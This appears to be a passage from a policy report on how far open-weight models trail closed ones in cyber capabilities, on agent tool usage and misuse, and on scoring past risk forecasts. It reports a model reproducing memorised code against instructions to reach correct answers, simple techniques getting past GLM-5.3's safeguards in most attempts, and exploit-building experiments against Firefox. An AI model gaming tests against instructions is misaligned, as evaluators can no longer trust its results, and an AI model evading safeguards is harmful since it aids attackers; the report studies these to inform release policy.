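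The most important limit is that the two open models matched closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps that UK AISI had seen. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend. A jump like that can suddenly and greatly lengthen open models' lag, even if they keep improving at the same speed. UK AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the jump.

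### American tests of three open models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, also tests models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, which matches the British results on narrow tasks. But the model's overall abilities were closer to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, so its lag depended on which abilities were measured.

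To combine many tests into one number, CAISI adapts a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ. The chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then compares the abilities of open and closed models over time. It reports ability on a scale where every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. In its May 2026 evaluation, CAISI scored DeepSeek V4-Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4-Pro would solve half the time.

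Evaluators reached very different conclusions about how far DeepSeek V4-Pro was behind:

| Basis for the estimate | Lag |
|---|---|
| Tests that DeepSeek chose and reported | About 2 months |
| UK AISI's narrow cyber tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI's simulated network | More than 7 months |
| CAISI's nine tests in five fields | About 8 months |

The first estimate deserves the least weight because DeepSeek could choose tests that suited its model. CAISI fixed its set of tests before seeing the results and included two whose questions were not public. Easy tests can also hide a gap between models. In CAISI's later assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one set of mathematics problems and Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. On an unpublished test of translating software into other programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%.

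*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two strongest closed models, but one success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

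The institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months. The assessment was preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from a single set of 41 tasks. The institutes also switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the comparison overstates what the public could do with those models. An attacker might get more help from a weaker open model than from a stronger hosted model that refuses the request.

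### What GLM-5.3 changed

GLM-5.3 came much closer to the leading models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, less than six months after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to do so. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

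Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its warnings about an open rival need outside confirmation, and two institutes have provided some. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the US government's standards institute, which includes CAISI, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for cybersecurity and put it about four months behind. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code.

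In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimated a longer lag in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, concluding that open models trail by six to seven months. They give GLM-5.3 a cyber score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). But Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August. If the lag is counted to that date, the same scores imply about four to six months, which is close to the American figure.

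Both ways of counting are reasonable. The lag at release measures how quickly a developer caught up, while the lag today grows by a month every month until somebody publishes a better open model. Rankings also depend on when they are made. Kimi K3 fell from third to ninth in the world in about two months, according to The Korea Times, because other companies had released better models.

Mantell and Stewart also gave Mythos Preview a score of 165, five points above GLM-5.3, although some of these scores come from only a few tests. So by October, evaluators disagreed about whether any open model had caught up with Mythos Preview.

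Memorisation makes the comparison even harder, because a model that has seen a solution may score as well as one that can work it out, but do worse on new problems. The security firm Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory in some of its tests, but The Straits Times reports that the model did so repeatedly. It reached correct answers this way, which Pogorelec (2026) calls cheating in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

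On at least one set of new problems, however, open models had no lag. The company A Security built new websites with planted flaws for its test, so no model could have seen them before. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, matching or beating five closed models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. The test did not include Anthropic's models, and each website had only 14 flaws, but it still shows that applying one estimate of the lag to all cyber tasks would be misleading.

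The lag may now be growing. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that it could reach nine months, because the United States had tightened rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies and American developers had strengthened their defences against distillation. If so, July's figure of four to seven months is not a reliable guide for a developer planning a release in 2027.

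### From published weights to wide use

A person who downloads a model may not be able to run it. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips, in a compressed form that stores each weight in one byte. eWeek reports that the model has 700 billion weights, so this form needs roughly 700 gigabytes of memory, while a good gaming graphics card has about 32. Someone without such hardware can pay a hosting company to run the model, but the company may notice misuse and close the account.

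Smaller models take longer to catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware matched leading models within a year or less. This is the best available estimate of how soon people can run a comparable model privately on their own hardware, but it describes general performance at a time when few models worked well as agents.

Even after an open model with a new ability is released, people have to find it, connect tools and learn what it does badly. Skilled attackers may manage this in days, while a small hospital may never try. No measurement covers this delay well, partly because nobody can count the private copies in use. The lag to the first open model is therefore a reasonable guide to when the most capable attackers could have an ability, but a poor guide to when most people will use it.

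### What a short lag means for a release

The lag limits how long staged release can give defenders a head start. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers wait an average of 13 months for a substitute, which now looks too long for any group that can run the best open models. Defenders also can't spend the whole period writing patches, because users need time to install them. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could produce working exploits, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

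The same limit affects proposals to slow AI development as a whole. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Dario Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without an agreed threshold, a government can always call for a larger lead before it slows down.

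People who judge a release by what it adds will see less point in restricting a model if others will publish a similar one within months. This argument is fair for a developer whose model is no better than existing open ones, but weak for the developer publishing the leading open model. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the best alternative for building exploits was Kimi K3, which was much weaker. The release itself shortened the time before this ability reached others, so a developer in that position can't treat the lag as independent of its own decision.

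Those who plan for the worst plausible use can accept that restriction delays the spread of abilities by only months in cybersecurity and still favour it in biology, where the lag could be different and defences take longer to put in place. Pilz and colleagues similarly advise governments to act early on abilities that strongly favour attackers, since a better model may not help defenders enough. Hardly anyone has measured the lag in biology. CAISI tested how readily GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions, but not whether the answers were correct.

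### Measuring the lag properly

Repeated tests on tasks fixed in advance would settle much of this. An independent body could write private tasks in, say, cybersecurity, biology, software and persuasion, and set several milestones in each field before seeing any results. It would test every leading open and closed model with the same budgets, once with a small budget and once with a large one, and replace any tasks that leaked. For each milestone it would record four dates:

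1. when a closed model first passed it
2. when an open model first passed it
3. when an open model passed it for less than a fixed price, such as $10 per task
4. when a model that runs on a home computer passed it

The testers would have to include milestones that open models had not yet passed. Suppose closed models have passed ten, and open models have matched six of them after an average of five months. The other four remain unmatched after eight months. Averaging only the six gives a lag of five months, but the true average is at least

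(6 × 5 + 4 × 8) / 10 = 6.2 months

Surveys of security teams and hosting companies could add a rough date for wide use, though they would miss people who run models privately.

Two or three years of such results would show whether the lag is stable enough to plan around. If the lag stayed near five months in cybersecurity but reached two years in biology, a developer could reasonably give defenders a short period of early access to cybersecurity abilities and restrict biology abilities for much longer. If it varied from two to ten months between models, no fixed period would be safe, and developers would need milestones like those Commey recommends.

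## What released models were used for, and how the forecasts fared

The lag determines when other people can get an ability, but not what they will do with it. Since at least 2019, companies and researchers have predicted how released models would be used, and there is now enough evidence to check some of those predictions. The evidence is most complete for ordinary use, because agents act on the outside world through tools, and people publish many of those tools openly.

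### What people connect to their agents

Stein, who works at AISI, looked for public MCP servers on GitHub, where programmers share code, and on Smithery, a directory of servers. He found 73,338 candidates. He then removed duplicates, servers that no GitHub user had starred, and pages that weren't servers, which left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

A language model then sorted the tools by area of work and by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for instance by sending an email. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees checked 100 tools each and agreed with about four-fifths of the model's labels. To estimate use, Stein counted monthly downloads from two sites that distribute software packages, though only about a fifth of the servers had download records.

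| Kind of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Software development and IT | 67% | 90% |
| Perception | 51% | 32% |
| Reasoning | 13% | 3% |
| Action | 36% | 65% |
| General-purpose (any of the above) | 14% | 45% |

People mostly installed tools that let agents change things, and they strongly preferred general tools such as browsers. Anyone judging use by what programmers were building would have wrongly expected agents mostly to read things.

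Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because people began installing tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. Stein's summary for AISI gives the starting share as 24%, so the 27% figure is approximate. Total downloads also rose, from about 80,000 a month in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026.

AI models increasingly help to write the tools. Stein searched each server's development history for traces of programming agents, such as a commit that names Claude Code as co-author. He found them in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and in 62% by February 2026. The true share is probably higher, since many people use agents without leaving such a trace. A developer that forecast the supply of tools from the number of programmers would therefore have been badly wrong.

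Downloads are only a rough measure of use, since a tool that somebody tries once counts as much as one that an agent uses all day. The figures also leave out servers that people reach over the internet without installing anything, and each installation counts towards every tool on the server. Stein compared the downloads with records of use from Smithery, where IT tools had 80% of uses, against 90% of downloads. So downloads seem to exaggerate the share of software work, though it is a large majority by both measures.

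### Tools as an early signal

Stein argues that public tools show what agents will soon do more widely. His example is the unofficial Google Calendar server, which appeared four months before Anthropic's own calendar tools and eight months before OpenAI's.

This is encouraging, but calendars are an obvious thing to connect to an assistant, and one success picked in hindsight doesn't show how often unofficial tools predict official ones. A fairer test would take every kind of unofficial tool published in, say, December 2024 and count how many had an official version a year later. If most did, regulators could treat a new kind of unofficial tool as a reasonable sign that an official one will follow, but if only one in 50 did, they would mostly be tracking hobby projects.

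Payments may provide such a test. Stein found that the number of servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. These tools were concentrated in cryptocurrencies, where transactions often can't be reversed. AISI monitored them in a trial with British financial authorities. The increase shows that many people want agents to be able to spend money, but not how much agents have spent. Banks and payment companies could find that out from their own records.

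Download figures are likely to become a weaker signal of how tools are used. An observer can guess why someone installs a tool for sending cryptocurrency, but a browser tool could book a flight or download malware, and the download figures would look the same. Stein suggests also monitoring published skills, since a skill often describes a particular task. He warns that the whole method will stop working if agents build tools on the spot, because no one would publish those.

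### Which jobs got tools

*Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), by the language model developer Cohere, describes 696,291 tools collected from seven public directories in May 2026. That is almost four times as many as Stein found three months earlier, but the number of tools probably didn't grow that fast. Cohere searched more directories, and Stein had excluded servers without a GitHub star.

The Cohere team measured the supply of tools but did not estimate their use. They compared each tool with the work tasks in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and asked a language model whether the tool could carry out the closest task from start to finish. Only 2.6% of the tools could. Most of the others covered a small part of a task, combined parts of several tasks, or existed to help agents run. The team found no tools for 419 of 923 occupations.

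Their results also allow a test of an earlier forecast. In 2023, before MCP existed, Eloundou and colleagues scored every task in O\*NET by whether a language model with suitable software could at least halve the time it takes. Across 178 occupations, these scores had a correlation of 0.54 with the share of tasks for which people later built tools, so they account for about 29% of the variation between occupations (0.54 squared). This is fairly good for a forecast about tools that nobody had yet written.

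The scores did much worse within jobs, where they did not predict whether tools would take over the routine or the specialised parts. Tools mostly took on specialised work in healthcare and computing, and routine work in law and sales. For 65 occupations, Cohere could compare the tools with surveys of what workers wanted automated. It found no relationship, but expert judgments of what was technically feasible did predict which tools people built.

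Forecasters have had some success with broad patterns of ordinary use, as the comparison with electricity would suggest. They predicted roughly which occupations would get tools, but not which parts of the work the tools would be used for.

### What is known about misuse

Most records of misuse come from companies that detected it. In 2025 Anthropic reported a cyber-espionage campaign whose operators relied on general-purpose tools for running code. Programmers use the same kinds of tools for ordinary work, so a list of suspicious tools would not have revealed the campaign. Stein thinks monitoring could still give some warning of crime if many people began downloading narrower tools, such as password-guessing programs.

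Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* (2026) reports that the security company ESET looked for harmful skills among 900,000 in public collections. Over the first half of 2026, the number it considered suspicious grew from about 10,000 to over 25,000, and the number it blocked as malicious grew from about 600 to over 3,000. The blocked skills are still only about one in 300, and the counts don't show how many people installed them. Criminals plant many of these skills hoping ordinary users will download them, so the count partly measures attacks on people who use agents rather than attacks by those people.

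*Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (September 2026), by the British defence think tank RUSI, found that most documented criminal use had involved closed models. One of its examples is a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment and romance fraud and to impersonate the police. OpenAI disrupted the network and reported it in July.

Misuse of a hosted model is much easier to detect than misuse of an open one, so a higher count of known cases involving closed models doesn't show that criminals prefer them, or that open models are less dangerous than people feared. Nobody knows the real detection rates, but suppose that companies detect one in five cases on their own systems, and that outsiders notice one in 50 cases involving open models. If the public record then held 200 cases with closed models and 20 with open ones, the true numbers would be 1,000 each.

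Attackers also have a reason to move to open models as these improve. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that fear of being watched had discouraged attackers from using the best hosted agents. He says GLM-5.2 removed that problem because it was the first widely respected open model that could work through long tasks, and a group could run it privately on eight data-centre chips. If he is right, public records would show a fall in detected misuse, which could be mistaken for a fall in actual misuse.

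### Misuse that took years to come to light

Terrorism shows how long a use of AI can stay hidden. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Antonia Juelich describes interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria, who said the group had used major AI systems since 2023 to improve its weapons, tactics and security. She did the interviews in the summer of 2025 and early 2026, so at least some of this use went on for about two years before a researcher learned of it.

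Former members may exaggerate or misremember, and it is hard to say how much the group gained. Some of the uses would have looked harmless to a company reviewing them. One was learning to jump motorcycles over trenches, which a stunt rider might also ask about.

According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism searched public sources and found more than 29,000 collections of model files on Hugging Face that their publishers advertised as uncensored or without safeguards. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the group found no evidence that terrorists or extremists were using the models. CBS News had earlier counted just over 8,000 models by searching for a single technical term, so the count depends a good deal on the search method.

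Both findings can be true. Former Boko Haram members said the well-known systems were helpful enough, so the group mostly didn't need an uncensored model. But anyone relying on the online search alone would probably have concluded that terrorists made little use of AI.

### An unplanned defensive use

People also failed to foresee some good uses, such as Hugging Face's use of open-weight models to investigate its break-in. Hosted models had blocked the company's reverse engineering, which means taking software apart to find out what it does. Attackers also do this to look for flaws in other people's software.

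Kapoor and colleagues had said in 2024 that open models would help defenders, and the NTIA had counted this among the benefits of open weights. It was much harder to foresee that one AI company's agents would be the intruders and that another company's safeguards would hinder the investigation. A developer listing the uses of its open model before release might have included "cyber defence" without realising that the model would matter most when hosted models refused to help.

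This is only one case, and Hugging Face has unusually skilled staff and its own computers. A hospital in the same position might not have managed it. But the case counts in favour of open release, and no estimate based on uses already observed would have included it.

### GPT-2

When OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 in February 2019, it warned that people could use such models to produce misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam and phishing. By the time it published that version in November, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

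Critics have since treated the episode as a false alarm, which seems right for GPT-2 itself. The model's writing often lost coherence after a few paragraphs, and a propagandist could get better text by paying a person to write it. But nine months was a short test, particularly as people had only the smaller versions for most of that time, and nobody could reliably recognise machine-written text in circulation.

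The forecast looks more accurate if it was about language models in general. The Cambodian network's impersonation of police officers is close to what OpenAI had described seven years earlier, though the network used a hosted model that was far more capable. OpenAI gave no date or quantity and didn't make clear which models its warning covered, so people can cite 2019 to call it wrong or 2026 to call it right.

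### The warnings of April 2026

The predictions about Claude Mythos Preview were more specific, and events tested them sooner. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects several from the week Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic wrote on 7 April that such abilities would spread before long and that the consequences "could be severe". Two days later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted chaos if attackers had the model. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it.

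Anthropic was right that the ability would spread. GLM-5.3's weights were public less than five months later, and in Anthropic's own tests the model was about as good at building exploits as Mythos Preview. If anything, Anthropic underestimated the speed. In June it predicted that many other companies would reach Mythos's level in six to 12 months, and Z.ai did so in less than three. The forecast can't be fully scored until June 2027 because it covered many companies.

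It had also warned that other developers might release such models without protection against misuse. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Attacks had also become cheaper. Kumari reports that in one Anthropic test, the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash turned two known browser flaws into a working exploit for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention.

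According to Epoch AI, early tests misled some of the sceptics who doubted that Mythos Preview was as capable as Anthropic claimed. Some of these tests used an older version of the model, which was about as good as GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks. Others were so easy that both models scored near the maximum. On harder tests, the April version was clearly ahead of GPT-5.5.

The predictions of harm have been less accurate so far. Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, was among those who had predicted chaos. In *AI #192*, published at the end of October, two months after GLM-5.3's release, he observed that researchers and hired testers had carried out most of the important break-ins and that there had been no major damage. He thought this would not last.

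Wiblin's version is harder to score because it was about what would happen if criminals had Mythos in April. They got a similar model at the end of August, after Anthropic's partners had spent months finding and fixing flaws. Anthropic's phrase "could be severe" is compatible with almost any outcome, so nobody can judge whether the company was too worried without knowing what probability it had in mind.

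### Would an open release have been fine?

Lambert, whose textbook explains how developers train models to use tools, had been sceptical of the alarm from the start, though less than usual. In April, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he accepted that the threat to computer systems was far more tangible than the mostly hypothetical dangers people had associated with GPT-4. By early October, GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible effect. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos with open weights in April. He thought there would have been more attacks, but that they would have accelerated existing trends rather than suddenly changed the kind of risk.

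Over the rest of October, software companies announced one critical flaw after another. The best known affected PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was now nervous about it, and that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how people maintain software.

The PHP flaws are weaker evidence against him than they may seem. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), security researchers found them using models from OpenAI and Google, and reported them so that PHP's maintainers could fix them. The discovery did not involve open weights. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found that by 26 October the confirmed victims were decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable.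 The events of October showed that AI had made serious flaws much easier to find, but neither side disputed that.

An experiment by Epoch AI bears more directly on his claim. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman, Barry et al., 2026) describes how the team, imitating an unsophisticated attacker, used GLM-5.3 to turn fixes that Firefox users had not yet received into exploits. In isolated tests, the model built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, taking 12 hours in the fastest case. For the most recent versions, it also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which the team reported to Mozilla and Mozilla fixed on 27 October.

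The result shows that the danger is real, but there are reasons not to read too much into it. The team spent over $100,000 on Firefox, mostly on preparation, after which each attack cost only $1,000. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome browser and failed. Lambert points out that a real attacker would also have to get people to visit the page and then find a use for the stolen files. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models will help attackers more than defenders.

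How much should a quiet month count for? Suppose that somebody expected open models like GLM-5.3 to cause one major disaster a year on average. If disasters are independent of one another, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is

exp(−*t*)

If disasters happened once a year on average, the chance of seeing none would be exp(−1/12) ≈ 92% over one month and 78% over three. Someone who initially thought "one disaster a year" and "none at all" equally likely should still give the first view a 44% chance after three quiet months. The lack of visible harm that Lambert noticed was good evidence against a forecast of immediate collapse, but very weak evidence against a forecast of a disaster every year or two.

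By late November, CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) had reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using cheap open models and illegally resold access to other models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not new in kind, and said ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all of them.

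This fits Lambert's prediction of an acceleration fairly well. It also fits the agency's earlier judgment, quoted by RUSI, that AI would "almost certainly" make intrusions more effective and that open models would bring in more attackers. Whether the result counts as "fine" depends mostly on how much trouble one had expected, and an organisation that was broken into in October would probably say it doesn't.

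But his claim about April remains untested, because GLM-5.3 was released after the world had been warned. Somebody could partly test it by having GLM-5.3 try to break into isolated copies of widely used software, using the versions from April and from September. If the model could break into far more of the April versions, an open release in April would have been considerably worse than what happened. If it made little difference which versions the model attacked, Lambert's argument would be much stronger, and the head start that Anthropic gave its partners would look less valuable.

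### Warnings that prevent what they predict

People forecast harm partly so that it can be prevented, which would make the forecast wrong. Suppose an expert predicts 100 serious break-ins, companies hurry to improve their defences, and 20 occur. Either the expert's estimate was five times too high or the defences stopped 80 attacks, and the total alone doesn't show which.

Comparisons between organisations that responded and similar ones that didn't can help. For instance, researchers could compare break-ins at Project Glasswing's partners with those at organisations of the same size and type outside the programme. This would understate the programme's effect, because Anthropic selected partners for their importance, which also makes them attractive targets, and because a flaw fixed by one partner protects everyone who uses the same software.

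Some defensive measures also cause harm. During the PHP scare, the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). A forecast that counts only successful break-ins would leave out this loss of access, and if the restrictions prevented attacks, there would be no break-ins to count.

Even after a successful attack, it can be hard to tell what part a model played. Investigators may find the malicious code but not the conversation that produced it. RUSI mentions a case from May in which Google was highly confident, but not certain, that criminals had developed an exploit with AI. Identifying the model is usually even harder, and the attackers might have succeeded without one.

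The companies that run open models for others don't necessarily know more about how the models are used. During Epoch AI's experiment, no provider, including Z.ai, refused the requests or intervened. The team had described the work as a security exercise, but its requests otherwise looked like a real attacker's. An estimate of GLM-5.3 misuse based on providers' reports would presumably have missed six successful attacks on Firefox.

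### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published a more deliberate attempt, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) imagine that such an attack has already happened and ask which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments led to it. They end with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack of this kind may occur.

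A prediction like this needs a definition of "major" that people agree on beforehand. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Stephen Casper defines it as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The figures come from laws on frontier AI, so Casper and his colleagues didn't choose them to suit their argument. With this definition, nobody can later exaggerate or play down an incident to make the prediction look right or wrong.

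"AI-enabled" is harder to define. An attacker who asked a chatbot for train times has used AI, but few people would blame the model for the attack. A usable rule might count an attack as AI-enabled only if investigators find evidence that the model helped with a necessary step that the attackers had failed at, or could not have attempted, without it.

Casper also expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. The prediction rules out only closed models with good safeguards, and after an attack few people would describe the safeguards as good. Juelich, another Belfer author, reports that US government investigators got viable attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in November, so a critic could call any of the four poorly safeguarded. The prediction would be much easier to test if an independent body rated each model's safeguards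 every few months and everyone agreed to use the last rating issued before the attack.

Casper also said in October that open models might match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by about Christmas, because they have stayed roughly six months behind. Scoring this forecast would require choosing a test and a probability. For example, Mythos 5 scored 78 on ExploitBench, so the forecast could be restated as "There is a 60% chance that an open-weight model will score at least 78 on ExploitBench by 31 December 2026."

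The usual way to score such a forecast is the Brier score,

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The 60% forecast would score (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if an open model reached 78 in time and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if none did. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 every time. One result proves little, since a good forecaster who says 60% will be on the wrong side two times in five. Over 50 forecasts, though, the average shows fairly well whose probabilities deserve attention.

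The nine predictions about how the first major attack will happen can't be scored this way until one occurs. That single event would settle all nine, so getting them all right would be less impressive than making nine correct predictions about separate events. Casper's remark that "something's eventually going to happen" can never be proved wrong, because it sets no deadline. It would be useful to add a yearly probability that at least one attack will pass the threshold, which could be scored every December even if no such attack had happened.
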